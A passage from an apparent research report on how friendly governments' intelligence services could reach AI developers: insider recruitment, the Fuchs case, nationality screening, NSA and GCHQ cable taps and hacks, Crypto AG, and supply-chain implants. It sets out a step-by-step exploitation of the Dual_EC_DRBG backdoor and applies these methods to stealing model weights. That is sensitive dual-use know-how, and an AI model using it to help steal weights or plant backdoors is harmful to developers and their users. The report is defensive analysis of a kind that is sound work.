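If a developer has an office in a friendly government's capital, that government can recruit employees there rather than in San Francisco. The French operation of the late 1980s used employees at American companies' European offices, and it was very probably the one that Cooper attributed to Country B. The French magazine L'Express reported in 1990 that the companies included IBM and Texas Instruments, and that the information went to Bull, a French computer maker. Pierre Marion, who ran the French foreign intelligence service in the early 1980s, said on American television in 1991 that France and the United States were allies in politics but competitors in economics and technology. The evidence consists of press reports, American intelligence assessments and Marion's interview, which is substantial but less than a trial would have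 produced.

An intelligence officer working in their own country can meet a recruit in an ordinary café without diplomatic cover, and the local police are unlikely to interfere. The recruit may see the request as patriotic, or worry that refusing will lead to a tax inspection. Leading American AI developers have research or engineering staff in cities such as London and Zurich. The developers could limit what staff in each office can access, but they could hardly run an office in Paris without hiring French people.

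A government can also pressure a company to hire someone. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged in a 2022 whistleblower complaint that the Indian government had forced Twitter to employ at least one government agent, who would have had access to a great deal of user data because Twitter controlled access poorly. He repeated the allegation to a Senate committee that September. Twitter said that his complaint was full of inaccuracies, and no court has ruled on the claim. A government could plausibly do this, since India's rules already required large social media companies to employ certain compliance staff who lived in the country. But that is weak evidence about any particular employee, and Zatko did not publicly name one.

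Recon Optical, a camera maker near Chicago, agreed in the mid-1980s to develop an airborne reconnaissance system for Israel, and under the contract several Israeli air force officers worked at its plant to follow progress. Recon stopped work in 1986 after a dispute over costs. As the officers left, guards found them removing boxes of documents, by press accounts about 50,000 pages. Some of the papers indicated that the officers had been passing the company's designs to an Israeli competitor. Arbitrators later ordered Israel to pay Recon about $3 million. Recon's system is very probably the reconnaissance system in Cooper's account of Country A.

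Recon knew who the officers were and whom they worked for, so a background check would have found nothing new. The company had let a customer's staff near designs that the customer wanted to own, and relied on the staff not to take them. An AI developer would take a similar risk if it let a foreign ministry's engineers work beside its own to adapt a model. Recon probably noticed only because the quarrel made its guards check what people were carrying out, and the same number of pages would now fit on a device smaller than a fingernail.

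### Klaus Fuchs and borrowed vetting

Partners also bring in people whom only they have vetted. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941, contacted Soviet intelligence within months and became a British citizen in 1942. In December 1943 he went to the United States with the British scientists joining the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. He worked at its Los Alamos laboratory from August 1944 and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

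General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had asked the British to vouch for their people. He wrote in his memoirs that he accepted their assurances and later came to believe that they had hardly investigated Fuchs. The British security service, MI5, had reports that Fuchs was a communist. One came from the German authorities, and MI5 gave it little weight because the Nazis called many of their opponents communists. MI5 files released decades later show that in early 1944 an officer advised against mentioning Fuchs's politics to the Americans. British officials had accepted the risk because they badly needed physicists, and they passed it on to the Americans without telling them.

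Fuchs betrayed Britain as well as the United States, and Britain was not trying to spy on Los Alamos through him. The Soviet Union was an ally of both countries at the time, which is one reason a British court sentenced him in 1950 for breaking the Official Secrets Act and not for treason. He received the maximum sentence of 14 years.

A developer relies on other organisations' vetting when it admits people such as a foreign government's model testers, a cloud provider's technicians or a contractor's cleaners without checking them itself. Checking them all again would be slow, and a partner government might refuse to share its files for fear of exposing its sources. The developer can still ask what checks a clearance involved, because a statement such as "We have no adverse information" could follow a careful search or no search at all.

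The loyal members of the British mission also took home what they had learned. After Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, British scientists built their own bomb, partly from that knowledge. The United States had invited the mission's members to do the work, so this was not theft. Once a partnership ends, a government or company can recover little of what its partner's experts have learned. An AI researcher who goes home after a two-year secondment could similarly help start a competing programme without taking any files.

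### Nationality as a screening test

Keeping foreigners away from secrets would have had mixed results in the cases above, though a company or government might be tempted to do so after a case like Alfozan's. The table also includes Theodore Hall, a physicist born in New York who, independently of Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb from Los Alamos.

| Insider | Government served | Strength of the evidence | Nationality at the time | Would excluding that government's citizens have kept him out? |
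|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | Saudi Arabia | Jury conviction | American | No |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | Saudi Arabia | Charges, no trial | Saudi | Yes |
| Officers at Recon Optical | Israel | Arbitration award | Israeli | Yes, but the contract provided for their presence |
| Klaus Fuchs, Los Alamos | Soviet Union | Confession and guilty plea | British, born in Germany | No |
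| Theodore Hall, Los Alamos | Soviet Union | Decoded Soviet messages and his own later statements | American | No |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | None alleged | Charged with illegal recording, no trial | Saudi | Yes, though nobody has shown that he worked for Saudi Arabia |

Nationality is somewhat relevant because a government has more influence over its own citizens. It issues their passports and may be able to help or harm their relatives. It can also appeal to their patriotism, as the Saudi royal allegedly did, or offer them a safe place to go, which Alzabarah used. A developer can therefore reasonably ask who could pressure a particular employee, and warn staff from countries with a record of applying such pressure.

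But a service can also recruit people without that influence. Abouammo, who was not a Saudi citizen, took money. Jonathan Pollard, an American navy analyst arrested in 1985 for giving secrets to Israel, was born in Texas. A service that expects a company to watch its country's citizens can recruit someone else, or conceal its role by using a recruiter from another country, so that neither the company nor the recruit knows which nationality matters. A nationality test is therefore weakest against the most careful services, which a developer should worry about most.

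A stricter rule that excluded everyone born abroad would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but not Hall, who was born in the United States. It would also have excluded Hans Bethe, the German-born head of the theoretical division in which Fuchs worked, and Enrico Fermi, the Italian who built the first nuclear reactor. AI developers depend on foreign talent to a similar degree. The research group MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 only 37% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in the United States.

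Even a narrow rule, excluding only citizens of friendly countries known to spy on companies, would affect many innocent people. Suppose that a developer has 5,000 employees, including 500 citizens of such countries, and that five employees are working for those countries, three of them among the 500. Someone in that group is then about 13.5 times as likely to be an agent as anyone else on the staff. Yet excluding the whole group would remove three agents and 497 innocent people, and leave two agents in place. The real number of agents is unknown, but unless it is very high, nearly everyone the rule excludes will be innocent.

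American law limits such rules. It generally forbids employers from rejecting people because of their national origin or favoring citizens over many permanent residents, with exceptions for some government work. Export controls usually treat permanent residents like citizens, so a standard export-control check would not have stopped Alfozan from working with controlled technology. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic went much further, because it covered the company's own non-citizen employees.

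Suspicion based on origin has also harmed people who were not spies. In 1999, the US government accused Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos, of mishandling nuclear secrets, after investigators had suspected him of spying for China. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before prosecutors dropped 58 of the 59 charges. He pleaded guilty to the remaining one, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him. Pernik made a related complaint that his client Alfozan's "national origin" had become the focus of the case, even though Alfozan had lived and raised a family in America for many years.

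Unfair treatment can also weaken security. An engineer from Riyadh or Paris who receives an odd job offer may be the only person who can tell the company about it, and is less likely to report it if they could lose their access as a result. A rule requiring all employees to report such approaches, and outside business roles like Alfozan's partnership in RAED, would also cover an American in Abouammo's position. The evidence that led OpenAI to Alfozan was a recorder behind a television and camera footage of him near a room he wasn't authorized to enter, and neither depended on knowing his nationality.

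## Interception and hacking of companies by Western agencies

An intelligence service can also attack a company from outside, by tapping its lines or breaking into its computers. Most public evidence that Western agencies have done this to companies in their own or friendly countries comes from internal NSA and GCHQ documents that Edward Snowden gave to journalists in 2013. The officials who wrote them were often promoting their work to colleagues, so the documents are better evidence of methods than of results.

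### Google's and Yahoo's private lines

Google and Yahoo kept users' data in several data centres around the world, so that a breakdown at one would not lose anything, and sent it between them over private fibre-optic cables. In October 2013 the journalist Barton Gellman and the security researcher Ashkan Soltani revealed that the NSA and GCHQ were copying traffic from those cables in a joint project called MUSCULAR. Their article, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Washington Post* (2014), draws on Snowden's documents and interviews with officials.

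The project exploited the fact that Google encrypted data travelling between users and the edge of its network, but not data travelling inside the network, even between continents. One NSA slide included a sketch of the point where the public internet meets Google's network, with a smiley face and a note that encryption is "added and removed here!"

GCHQ stored three to five days of the copied traffic at a time. NSA software then decoded the two companies' internal data formats and kept only what the agency wanted. In the 30 days ending in early January 2013, the project sent 181,280,466 records to NSA headquarters, including the contents of messages and details of who had written to whom. The British operators let the NSA contribute 100,000 search terms, though Gellman and Soltani doubted that these could account for so many records.

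A reporter asked Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, about the story before either of them had read it. According to Reason, he answered that "we do not have access to Google servers, Yahoo servers". That may well have been true, but it did not address the article's claim, which was about the cables between the data centres. Gellman told PBS NewsHour that officials had not denied any of the facts in the article. He also admitted that he did not know where the tap was or exactly how it worked. Apart from the NSA's own description, his evidence was that the agency had data in formats that existed only on the companies' private networks. Both companies said they had not given the NSA access, and Google's chief legal officer said the company was "outraged".

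The NSA could already order Google and Yahoo to hand over users' data through the court-supervised PRISM programme. Tapping cables abroad freed it from that court's oversight, because a presidential order governed the work and let the agency presume that anyone using a foreign line was a foreigner. In 2011 the same court had ruled a much smaller programme of this kind on American soil illegal. The office of the director of national intelligence denied using the order to get around the law. But an American company still lost much of its legal protection against its own government when it sent data between two sites abroad. Through MUSCULAR, the American government also helped a foreign agency, GCHQ, obtain the private traffic of two American companies.

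### Belgacom's engineers

Belgacom, now called Proximus, is Belgium's largest telephone company, and the Belgian state owns most of it. A subsidiary connects phone companies in different countries, and its routers carried internet traffic from the smartphones of people travelling abroad. *Mobile Networks in World*, a set of leaked GCHQ slides, says the goal was to control those routers so that the agency could intercept particular travellers' phones. NATO and the main EU institutions were also Belgacom customers, which might have been another reason to break in.

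GCHQ began by targeting Belgacom's engineers. Its analysts found the internet addresses that the company's maintenance and security staff used, then searched intercepted traffic for accounts that logged in from them. Some were LinkedIn accounts. When a targeted engineer opened LinkedIn, GCHQ sent a fake page that installed malware on the engineer's computer. It hacked three engineers who had access to sensitive parts of the network and stole the credentials it needed to get further into it.

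GCHQ was "getting close" to the core routers when it made the slides. The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018) describes other classified reports that called the operation "hugely successful". These reports indicate that GCHQ reached the most sensitive parts of the network in stages during 2011.

An email server at Belgacom began to malfunction in the summer of 2012, but staff thought it was an ordinary fault. They did not recognise the intrusion until June 2013, about two and a half years after it began. The malware deleted itself that August. Investigators had already copied it, but they could not fully decrypt the files it had collected and never established exactly what GCHQ had taken. Belgacom announced that there was "no indication of any impact" on customers, which is hard to reconcile with GCHQ's account. The company had to replace thousands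 of computers and later committed more than $55 million to improving its security.

Belgian police traced the stolen data to servers that the hackers had rented under false names, in some cases with prepaid cards bought in Britain. The malware also contained the names of a hacking tool that appears in Snowden's documents. Investigators thought this evidence too circumstantial for a court. They did not treat Snowden's documents as direct evidence because the documents had come from the press. Europol, the EU's police agency, refused to help. According to The Intercept's anonymous sources, a senior prosecutor rejected the idea of questioning Snowden for fear of upsetting the United States. Britain has never acknowledged the operation, and GCHQ said only that its work was lawful, necessary and proportionate.

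Alexander De Croo, the Belgian minister responsible for telecoms, suggested in 2016 that Belgium's intelligence services might have agreed to the hack of Belgacom. He offered no evidence and said he did not have access to everything. Even so, a company in Belgacom's position could not be sure that its own government had opposed the attack.

### The keys in Gemalto's SIM cards

A SIM card contains a secret key, and the phone company holds a copy. On older networks, anyone with the key can decrypt intercepted calls, including calls they recorded before they had it. Gemalto, a company registered in the Netherlands, made about two billion SIM cards a year for some 450 phone companies. It put the keys on the cards and sent the copies to the phone companies.

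GCHQ's *PCS Harvesting at Scale* (2010) describes how analysts collected SIM encryption keys in transit. SIM makers and phone companies often sent each other the keys by email or file transfer with weak encryption, or occasionally none. GCHQ searched its stores of intercepted messages for terms that tend to appear beside keys, and noted which email addresses were worth watching. In one two-week trial it obtained nearly 8,000 keys from the emails of 130 people, and in another, 85,000 from six addresses, according to The Intercept (2015). The method failed against Pakistani networks, and GCHQ's analysts suspected that these networks used more secure transfers.

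On a separate slide, a GCHQ officer claimed that the agency had planted malware on several of Gemalto's computers and wrote that "we believe we have their entire network". GCHQ had also read employees' emails and obtained some of their Facebook passwords to find people with access to the keys.

Gemalto's security team at first found no trace of a hack. Six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) announced that an NSA and GCHQ operation had "probably happened", because it had detected two sophisticated attacks in the period. It insisted that the attacks had reached only its office networks, where it did not store keys, and could not have led to a massive theft. It had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve phone companies in the documents, including the Somali one from which GCHQ reportedly took 300,000 keys. Only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one GCHQ table came from SIM suppliers.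 Gemalto also said that stolen keys would be useless against newer 3G and 4G phones.

Outside experts were unconvinced by Gemalto's denial. Tom's Hardware's *Gemalto Claims GCHQ, NSA Didn't Compromise Its Keys, Security Experts Remain Skeptical* quotes Ronald Prins, co-founder of the Dutch security company that had helped investigate the Belgacom hack, as saying that nobody could properly examine such complex systems so quickly. The cryptographer Matthew Green had earlier told The Intercept that keys would matter more on 3G and 4G networks, because the encryption on those networks was harder to break by other means.

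The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. GCHQ's report is good evidence that the agency collected keys in bulk in transit between companies, probably mostly from businesses other than Gemalto. The claim about Gemalto's entire network rests on one slide, whose author was not certain. But Gemalto could not have ruled out after six days that GCHQ had got further. Gemalto decided not to sue because it thought the case would be hard to prove.

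### How one ally's access reaches others

In 2004 the United States handed its satellite listening station at Bad Aibling, in Bavaria, to the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. In return, the BND searched the satellite traffic for phone numbers, email addresses and other terms that the NSA supplied, and shared the results. By 2013 the NSA had supplied about 690,000 telephone terms and 7.8 million internet terms, though up to 20 spellings of a single address counted separately.

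The BND is not allowed to spy on Germans, so it filtered the NSA's search terms. The filter recognised email addresses ending in .de, but it usually missed Germans who used Hotmail. Until late 2013, the filter did little to protect other Europeans. Parliament's inquiry asked to see the terms that the BND had rejected, but the government refused and appointed Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge, to examine them. *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* (2015) summarises his report.

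The main list contained 39,082 rejected terms, and most of their targets were European government agencies. A separate list held 74 telephone terms that BND staff had found at the end of 2005. Of these, 52 belonged to EADS, the aerospace group now called Airbus, and 22 to its helicopter subsidiary, Eurocopter. Other terms belonged to German companies in Germany and abroad. About 250 terms for German targets had been active for a time, which broke German law and the two countries' 2002 agreement.

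Graulich could not establish whether the NSA was conducting economic espionage, because he did not know why it had chosen these companies. Only NSA staff could see the reasons for the internet terms. The station mostly intercepted satellite links to the Middle East, Afghanistan and Africa, so a search for Airbus would have found little of the company's everyday business in Europe. It might have found negotiations with a Gulf airline, but also a suspicious arms sale. The BND was doing similar things for itself, and its search terms included the American arms manufacturer Lockheed.

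Denmark gave the NSA more direct access. Its military intelligence service, FE, tapped internet cables on Danish soil using equipment supplied by the NSA, including the agency's search system XKEYSCORE, according to *Danish military intelligence uses XKEYSCORE to tap cables* (2020). Data Center Dynamics reported that FE stored the data at a military base near Copenhagen, in a data centre to which the NSA had full access. Such arrangements were common. Statewatch's *EU states let NSA tap data cables, Danish media say* cites an NSA document on the RAMPART-A programme, which had access through foreign partners to more than 3 terabits of traffic per second.

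In May 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the NSA had used this access to spy on the German chancellor Angela Merkel and other European politicians. DR relied on nine sources who described a secret FE investigation from 2015. Trine Bramsen, the defence minister, would not confirm the story but wrote that "systematic interception of close allies is unacceptable", according to CPH Post's *Denmark allows NSA espionage via Danish cables* (2021). Danish and NSA officials declined to comment.

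DR had already reported in 2020 that the NSA used the system against the Danish defence firm Terma and two European manufacturers, Saab and Eurofighter. The two manufacturers were competing with Lockheed Martin to sell Denmark fighter jets, and Denmark bought Lockheed's F-35. The search terms allegedly included the email addresses and phone numbers of Terma employees, according to The War Zone's *NSA Spied On Denmark As It Chose Its Future Fighter Aircraft*.

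This case resembles commercial spying more than the others do, but published accounts do not show that Lockheed received anything. Terma makes parts for the F-35, so the NSA may also have wanted to know whether a supplier was protecting American secrets. A Danish commission of inquiry cleared FE of wrongdoing in December 2021, but it kept most of its report secret and focused mainly on FE's own conduct.

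### How old the evidence is

| Operation | Latest dated activity | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemalto | May 2011 | Leaked GCHQ documents; the company's records of two attacks |
| MUSCULAR | January 2013 | Leaked NSA documents; interviews with officials |
| Belgacom | August 2013 | Leaked GCHQ slides; malware that investigators copied |
| BND search terms | May 2015, when the BND stopped using the NSA's internet terms | A former judge's examination of the lists |
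| Danish cables | 2017, according to Whistleblower Network News | Unnamed sources describing internal Danish reports |

The Snowden documents are strong evidence of what the NSA and GCHQ could do by 2013 and were willing to do to friendly countries' companies, but not of what either agency does now. Google and many other companies have since encrypted their internal lines, and Obama's 2014 directive restricted commercial spying, at least formally. The documents also come from a small group of agencies that work closely together, so the French or Israeli services may look more restrained only because nobody leaked their files.

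More recent evidence is thinner. If DR's sources are right, the Danish searches of 2015 and 2017 took place after both the leaks and Obama's directive. In 2019 Reuters reported that hackers working for Western intelligence had broken into Yandex, the Russian search company, in late 2018, looking for technical information on how it authenticated users' accounts. They used Regin, malware that researchers had also linked to the Belgacom hack. Yandex said it had stopped the attack before it did any damage.

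In January 2025 China's computer emergency centre accused American intelligence of stealing trade secrets from a large Chinese technology company. China has obvious reasons to make this accusation. Both companies were in rival countries, so the two cases suggest that Western agencies still hack technology companies, but they are not evidence that the agencies still hack companies in allied countries.

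The NSA and GCHQ could do all this in 2011 and are probably no less capable now, though some of their old methods no longer work. A developer could reasonably assume that both agencies are able to mount similar operations today. It is much less certain that either would choose to do so against a particular developer.

### The same methods against an AI developer

None of the leaked documents describes an attack on an AI developer, so any comparison is an inference. But the agencies repeatedly exploited three weaknesses that AI developers also have: staff with wide access, internal communication lines and suppliers.

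In 2012 an NSA official wrote on an internal discussion board that he hunted system administrators, the people who keep computer networks running, because they already had the "keys to the kingdom" (The Intercept, 2014). The administrators themselves were not suspected of anything. His method was to find an administrator's internet address, match it to a personal email or Facebook account, and use that account to infect the person's computer. He wanted to compile a list of administrators around the world in advance, so that the agency could attack as soon as someone of interest used one of their networks. The NSA would not discuss the posts, but said that its work had to serve a valid intelligence requirement.

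At an AI developer, the closest equivalents to Belgacom's engineers are those who run the clusters, the large groups of linked computers that train models. Some of them can probably access the stored weights. GCHQ's method at Belgacom relied on websites that did not encrypt their pages, so it would rarely work now. An agency could instead send an engineer a convincing email or exploit a flaw in their phone. These attacks can succeed even if the engineer is loyal and careful, so they are harder to prevent by vetting staff.

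Developers also send data between sites, as Google and Yahoo did. Copying a finished model from one data centre to another sends all its weights down the line. A two-terabyte model takes about 40 seconds to cross a 400-gigabit-per-second link, and GCHQ's store for MUSCULAR could hold days of traffic. Limits on how fast data can leave a developer's network would not stop this theft, because the developer is sending the weights itself and the tap only copies them. Encrypting the line would stop it unless the agency also had the keys, and the Gemalto operation shows how much effort agencies will put into getting them.

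An attacker may find it easier to hack a company's supplier than the company itself. GCHQ also broke into Comfone and Mach, two companies that settled bills between mobile phone networks, and learned about their encrypted links to those networks, according to SiliconANGLE's *How GCHQ faked LinkedIn and Slashdot to hack Belgacom, OPEC & others* (2013). Many AI developers rent computers from cloud providers, whose administrators maintain the machines that hold the weights. If an agency hacked one of those administrators, the developer might see nothing unusual on its own systems and would depend on the provider to notice. Even Belgacom, which had full access to its own network, took more than two years to notice that it had been hacked.

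A friendly agency may be more likely to hack a developer to reach its customers than to steal its technology. In the Google, Belgacom and Gemalto operations, the agencies mainly wanted to read other people's communications and showed little interest in the companies' technology. An agency with the same priorities would look first for a developer's user data. It might need data from only a few accounts, and taking that would be far harder to notice than stealing a model.

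## Backdoors in products, standards and shipments

An intelligence agency has less need to break into a company that uses equipment the agency has already weakened. It can weaken equipment by secretly owning the manufacturer, influencing the design or tampering with shipments. AI developers are exposed to all three methods because they buy chips, servers and security software. Somebody could also tamper with the models they sell before customers receive them.

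### The spies who owned Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments for their diplomatic and military messages. According to the German broadcaster DW, the CIA and West Germany's BND signed a secret agreement in 1970 and then ran the company together. They rigged its machines so that their codebreakers could easily read the messages. The Daily Herald, reprinting a Washington Post investigation, reported that more than 120 countries were customers, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican.

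The owners supplied secure machines to a few close allies and rigged ones to almost everyone else. The United States used the rigged machines to read the messages of Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, all of which were or later became NATO members. Its eagerness to spy on allies troubled the Germans.

The evidence is unusually good. The journalists obtained an internal CIA history from 2004 and a German intelligence oral history from 2008, though Gizmodo points out that they never explained how they got them. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the main facts in 2020 and found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993. The CIA's description of the operation as the intelligence coup of the century deserves more caution because the agency was judging its own work.

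Most of Crypto AG's employees did not know who owned it, and good engineers were a problem for the owners. In 1977 the company dismissed Peter Frutiger after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Frutiger had visited Damascus to handle complaints about the machines and had apparently fixed their weaknesses on his own initiative. A customer who questioned the company's staff would mostly have met honest people who believed in the product. An AI developer that vets a supplier by interviewing its engineers could be falsely reassured in the same way.

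### A random-number generator with a secret key

Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict them can work out the keys without breaking the encryption itself. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, recommended four random-number generators, including a slow, odd one called Dual_EC_DRBG.

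It uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a large set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. Computers can do this quickly even for very large numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to work out the number from the starting point and the result on a curve of this size. The standard gives two points, P and Q, for everyone to use. Some number e satisfies P = eQ, but a person who has only P and Q cannot feasibly find e.

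The generator keeps a secret number s, called its state. If x(A) means the first coordinate of a point A, each round goes like this:

1. The generator computes r = x(sP).
2. It outputs x(rQ), leaving out 16 of the 256 bits.
3. It computes x(rP), which becomes the new s.

An eavesdropper who sees the output knows most of x(rQ), but needs x(rP) to predict the next round. Somebody who knows e can get from one to the other with a single multiplication:

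e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP

The attacker can easily try all 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits and discard those that do not match a point on the curve. Multiplying each remaining point by e gives a candidate for the generator's new state. The attacker runs the generator forward from each candidate and keeps the one whose output matches the bytes that come next. After that, the attacker can compute everything the generator produces until it receives fresh randomness.

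Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, presented this attack in 2007 in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They showed that e must exist, because the number of points on the curve is prime, and noted that the standard did not state where Q came from. A designer would know e if they had chosen Q as a secret multiple of P, but not if they had chosen it at random. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, so Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anybody of planting a backdoor.

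#### Did the NSA know the number?

Nobody has published proof that it did, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. The NSA generated Q and has never explained how. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that, according to a leaked memo, the agency had become the sole editor of the standard. The standard described how users could generate their own points but discouraged them from doing so.

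A revision in March 2007 also looks suspicious. Some programs mix additional data into the generator's state before each request. Under the 2006 text, this made e useless to an attacker. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the revision added a step that let the attack work again if the attacker could guess the additional data. The official reason was to protect earlier output from an attacker who had learned the current state. That is a real security concern, so the revision could have been innocent, but together with the other evidence it makes an NSA backdoor very probable.

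#### RSA, Juniper and the withdrawal

The American company RSA sold BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies used to add encryption to their products. RSA made Dual_EC_DRBG the toolkit's default in 2004, two years before NIST published the standard. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that set this default. Asecuritysite's *Dual EC* reproduces part of RSA's reply, in which the company said it made the decision in the context of an industry-wide effort. RSA denied ever having meant to weaken its products, but that denial does not rule out the payment.

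The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) that RSA had warned developers that September not to use the default. NIST advised against the generator the same month and dropped it from its recommendations in 2014. Shumow and Ferguson had published their warning about seven years earlier, but it took Snowden's leaks to make most companies act on it.

The American company Juniper used the generator in its NetScreen firewalls, which also encrypted traffic between customers' offices. Juniper thought it had avoided the danger because it had chosen its own Q and fed the output into a second, sounder generator. But an independent researcher, Willem Pinckaers, found a coding error that made the firewalls skip the second generator, as CIO reported. The firewalls therefore revealed raw output from Dual_EC_DRBG.

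In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with a different one. The intruder presumably knew the matching e, and so could decrypt customers' traffic just by listening to it. Juniper did not announce the change until December 2015. In 2021 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the intruders were Chinese. If so, China needed only to replace Q to exploit a weakness that the NSA very probably designed for its own use. A similar weakness in the encryption between an AI developer's data centres would expose its weights without any sign of a break-in.

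### Undercover staff and opened parcels

In October 2014 The Intercept published NSA documents describing what the agency called its "core secrets". One, a 2004 briefing sheet for the few officials allowed to know these secrets, confirmed that the NSA worked with particular American companies to make their encryption products exploitable, and that it had similar arrangements with foreign companies. The companies may have agreed to this, whereas Britain has legally ordered a company to weaken its encryption.

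Other documents in the set suggest that the NSA had people working under cover at or with companies. They also describe a unit called TAREX, which carried out "supply chain-enabling" work and had staff in Germany, South Korea and China. The documents are mainly guides to which facts are secret. They do not name the companies, describe any specific operation or make clear whether the undercover staff worked at American firms. They are good evidence that such work existed but provide little evidence of how common it was.

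A June 2010 report by an NSA manager describes how the agency intercepted shipments. NSA staff diverted servers and routers that a target had ordered, took them to a secret workshop and installed implants that would later contact the agency. They repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph shows people opening a box with the logo of Cisco, the American router maker. One implant, in equipment for Syria's state telephone company, made contact after several months and gave the NSA access to the country's mobile network.

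Cisco said it had not known, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. Cisco later began sending some customers' equipment to unrelated addresses to make it harder for an agency to identify the customer. The method used on the shipment to Syria would also work on one to a friendly country such as France. It does not require the manufacturer's help or a design flaw, and inspecting the factory would not detect it.

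A developer that orders thousands of identical servers has some protection, because an agency may not know which ones will hold anything valuable. But few buyers could take apart every machine to check for tampering, and an agency might instead target the few devices that manage all the others.

### Tracking AI chips

American authorities already put hidden devices into some shipments of AI hardware. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that officials were secretly placing location trackers in shipments they thought might be diverted to China. Officials tracked only selected shipments under investigation, according to Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Crouse (2025) wrote in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* that the trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside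 the servers, which came from Dell and Super Micro and contained Nvidia and AMD chips.

Fortune (2025) pointed out that American police have used trackers like this for decades. A tracker shows where a server went but gives no access to its data. However, someone who can open a server to hide a tracker could also hide something worse, and the customer would have no way of knowing which one was there.

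The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism for detecting whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections, and the department would have up to a year to impose it. Rehman objects that a smuggler who expects an inspection could move the chips first.

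The chip industry called the requirements untested and perhaps impossible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

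On 30 November, Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out its AI chips, would have to use its location-checking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, and its records feed into Commerce Department audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face questions in Congress about chips that had reached China.

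EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software relies partly on how long signals take to travel. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must therefore be within about 1,000 kilometres of it, because the signal travels both ways. An operator can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. The system also has to confirm that the answer came from the right chip and not from another machine nearby.

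In early December 2026 the tracking requirement was close to becoming law, but Congress had not passed it. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the plan needed, and that Congress had passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

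If a developer rents chips from a French neocloud, the new arrangement lets an American company, and through it the American government, learn where those chips are and something about how much computing power the developer has. It does not reveal the weights, and nothing in Nvidia's description suggests that the software can read a customer's model or shut down a chip.

In the longer term, low-level monitoring software on every server would be an attractive way in for an agency that could tamper with its updates. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence as an open-source project, so customers can look for suspicious code. But they would also have to check that the program on their servers matches the code they read.

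### China's accusation against Nvidia

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it claimed was a backdoor in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Its announcement cited American proposals for tracking chips and remarks by American experts, but included no technical evidence.

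Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, replied in August. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that the company's chips contained any of these things and argued that they never should. Reber wrote that a hidden way to disable a chip would be a gift to hackers. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the NSA promoted in 1993 and that would have let the government read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and customers did not trust it.

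Reber's argument is good, and Juniper's experience supports it. His denial is weaker evidence, because Crypto AG would also have denied being rigged, and most of its staff would have believed the denial. The lack of any published discovery of a backdoor is probably stronger evidence. Chinese engineers have had plenty of Nvidia chips to examine, and their government has strong reason to publicise any backdoor they find. But a hidden circuit can be extremely hard to find among billions of transistors, so the lack of a discovery makes a backdoor less likely without ruling it out. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a backdoor accusation serves that purpose nearly as well without proof.

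Reber did allow for "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as a phone's location finder. Fleet Intelligence was optional for customers when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to run it, so it no longer fits Reber's description, though it is still neither secret nor built into the chip.

### Models with hidden triggers and loyalties

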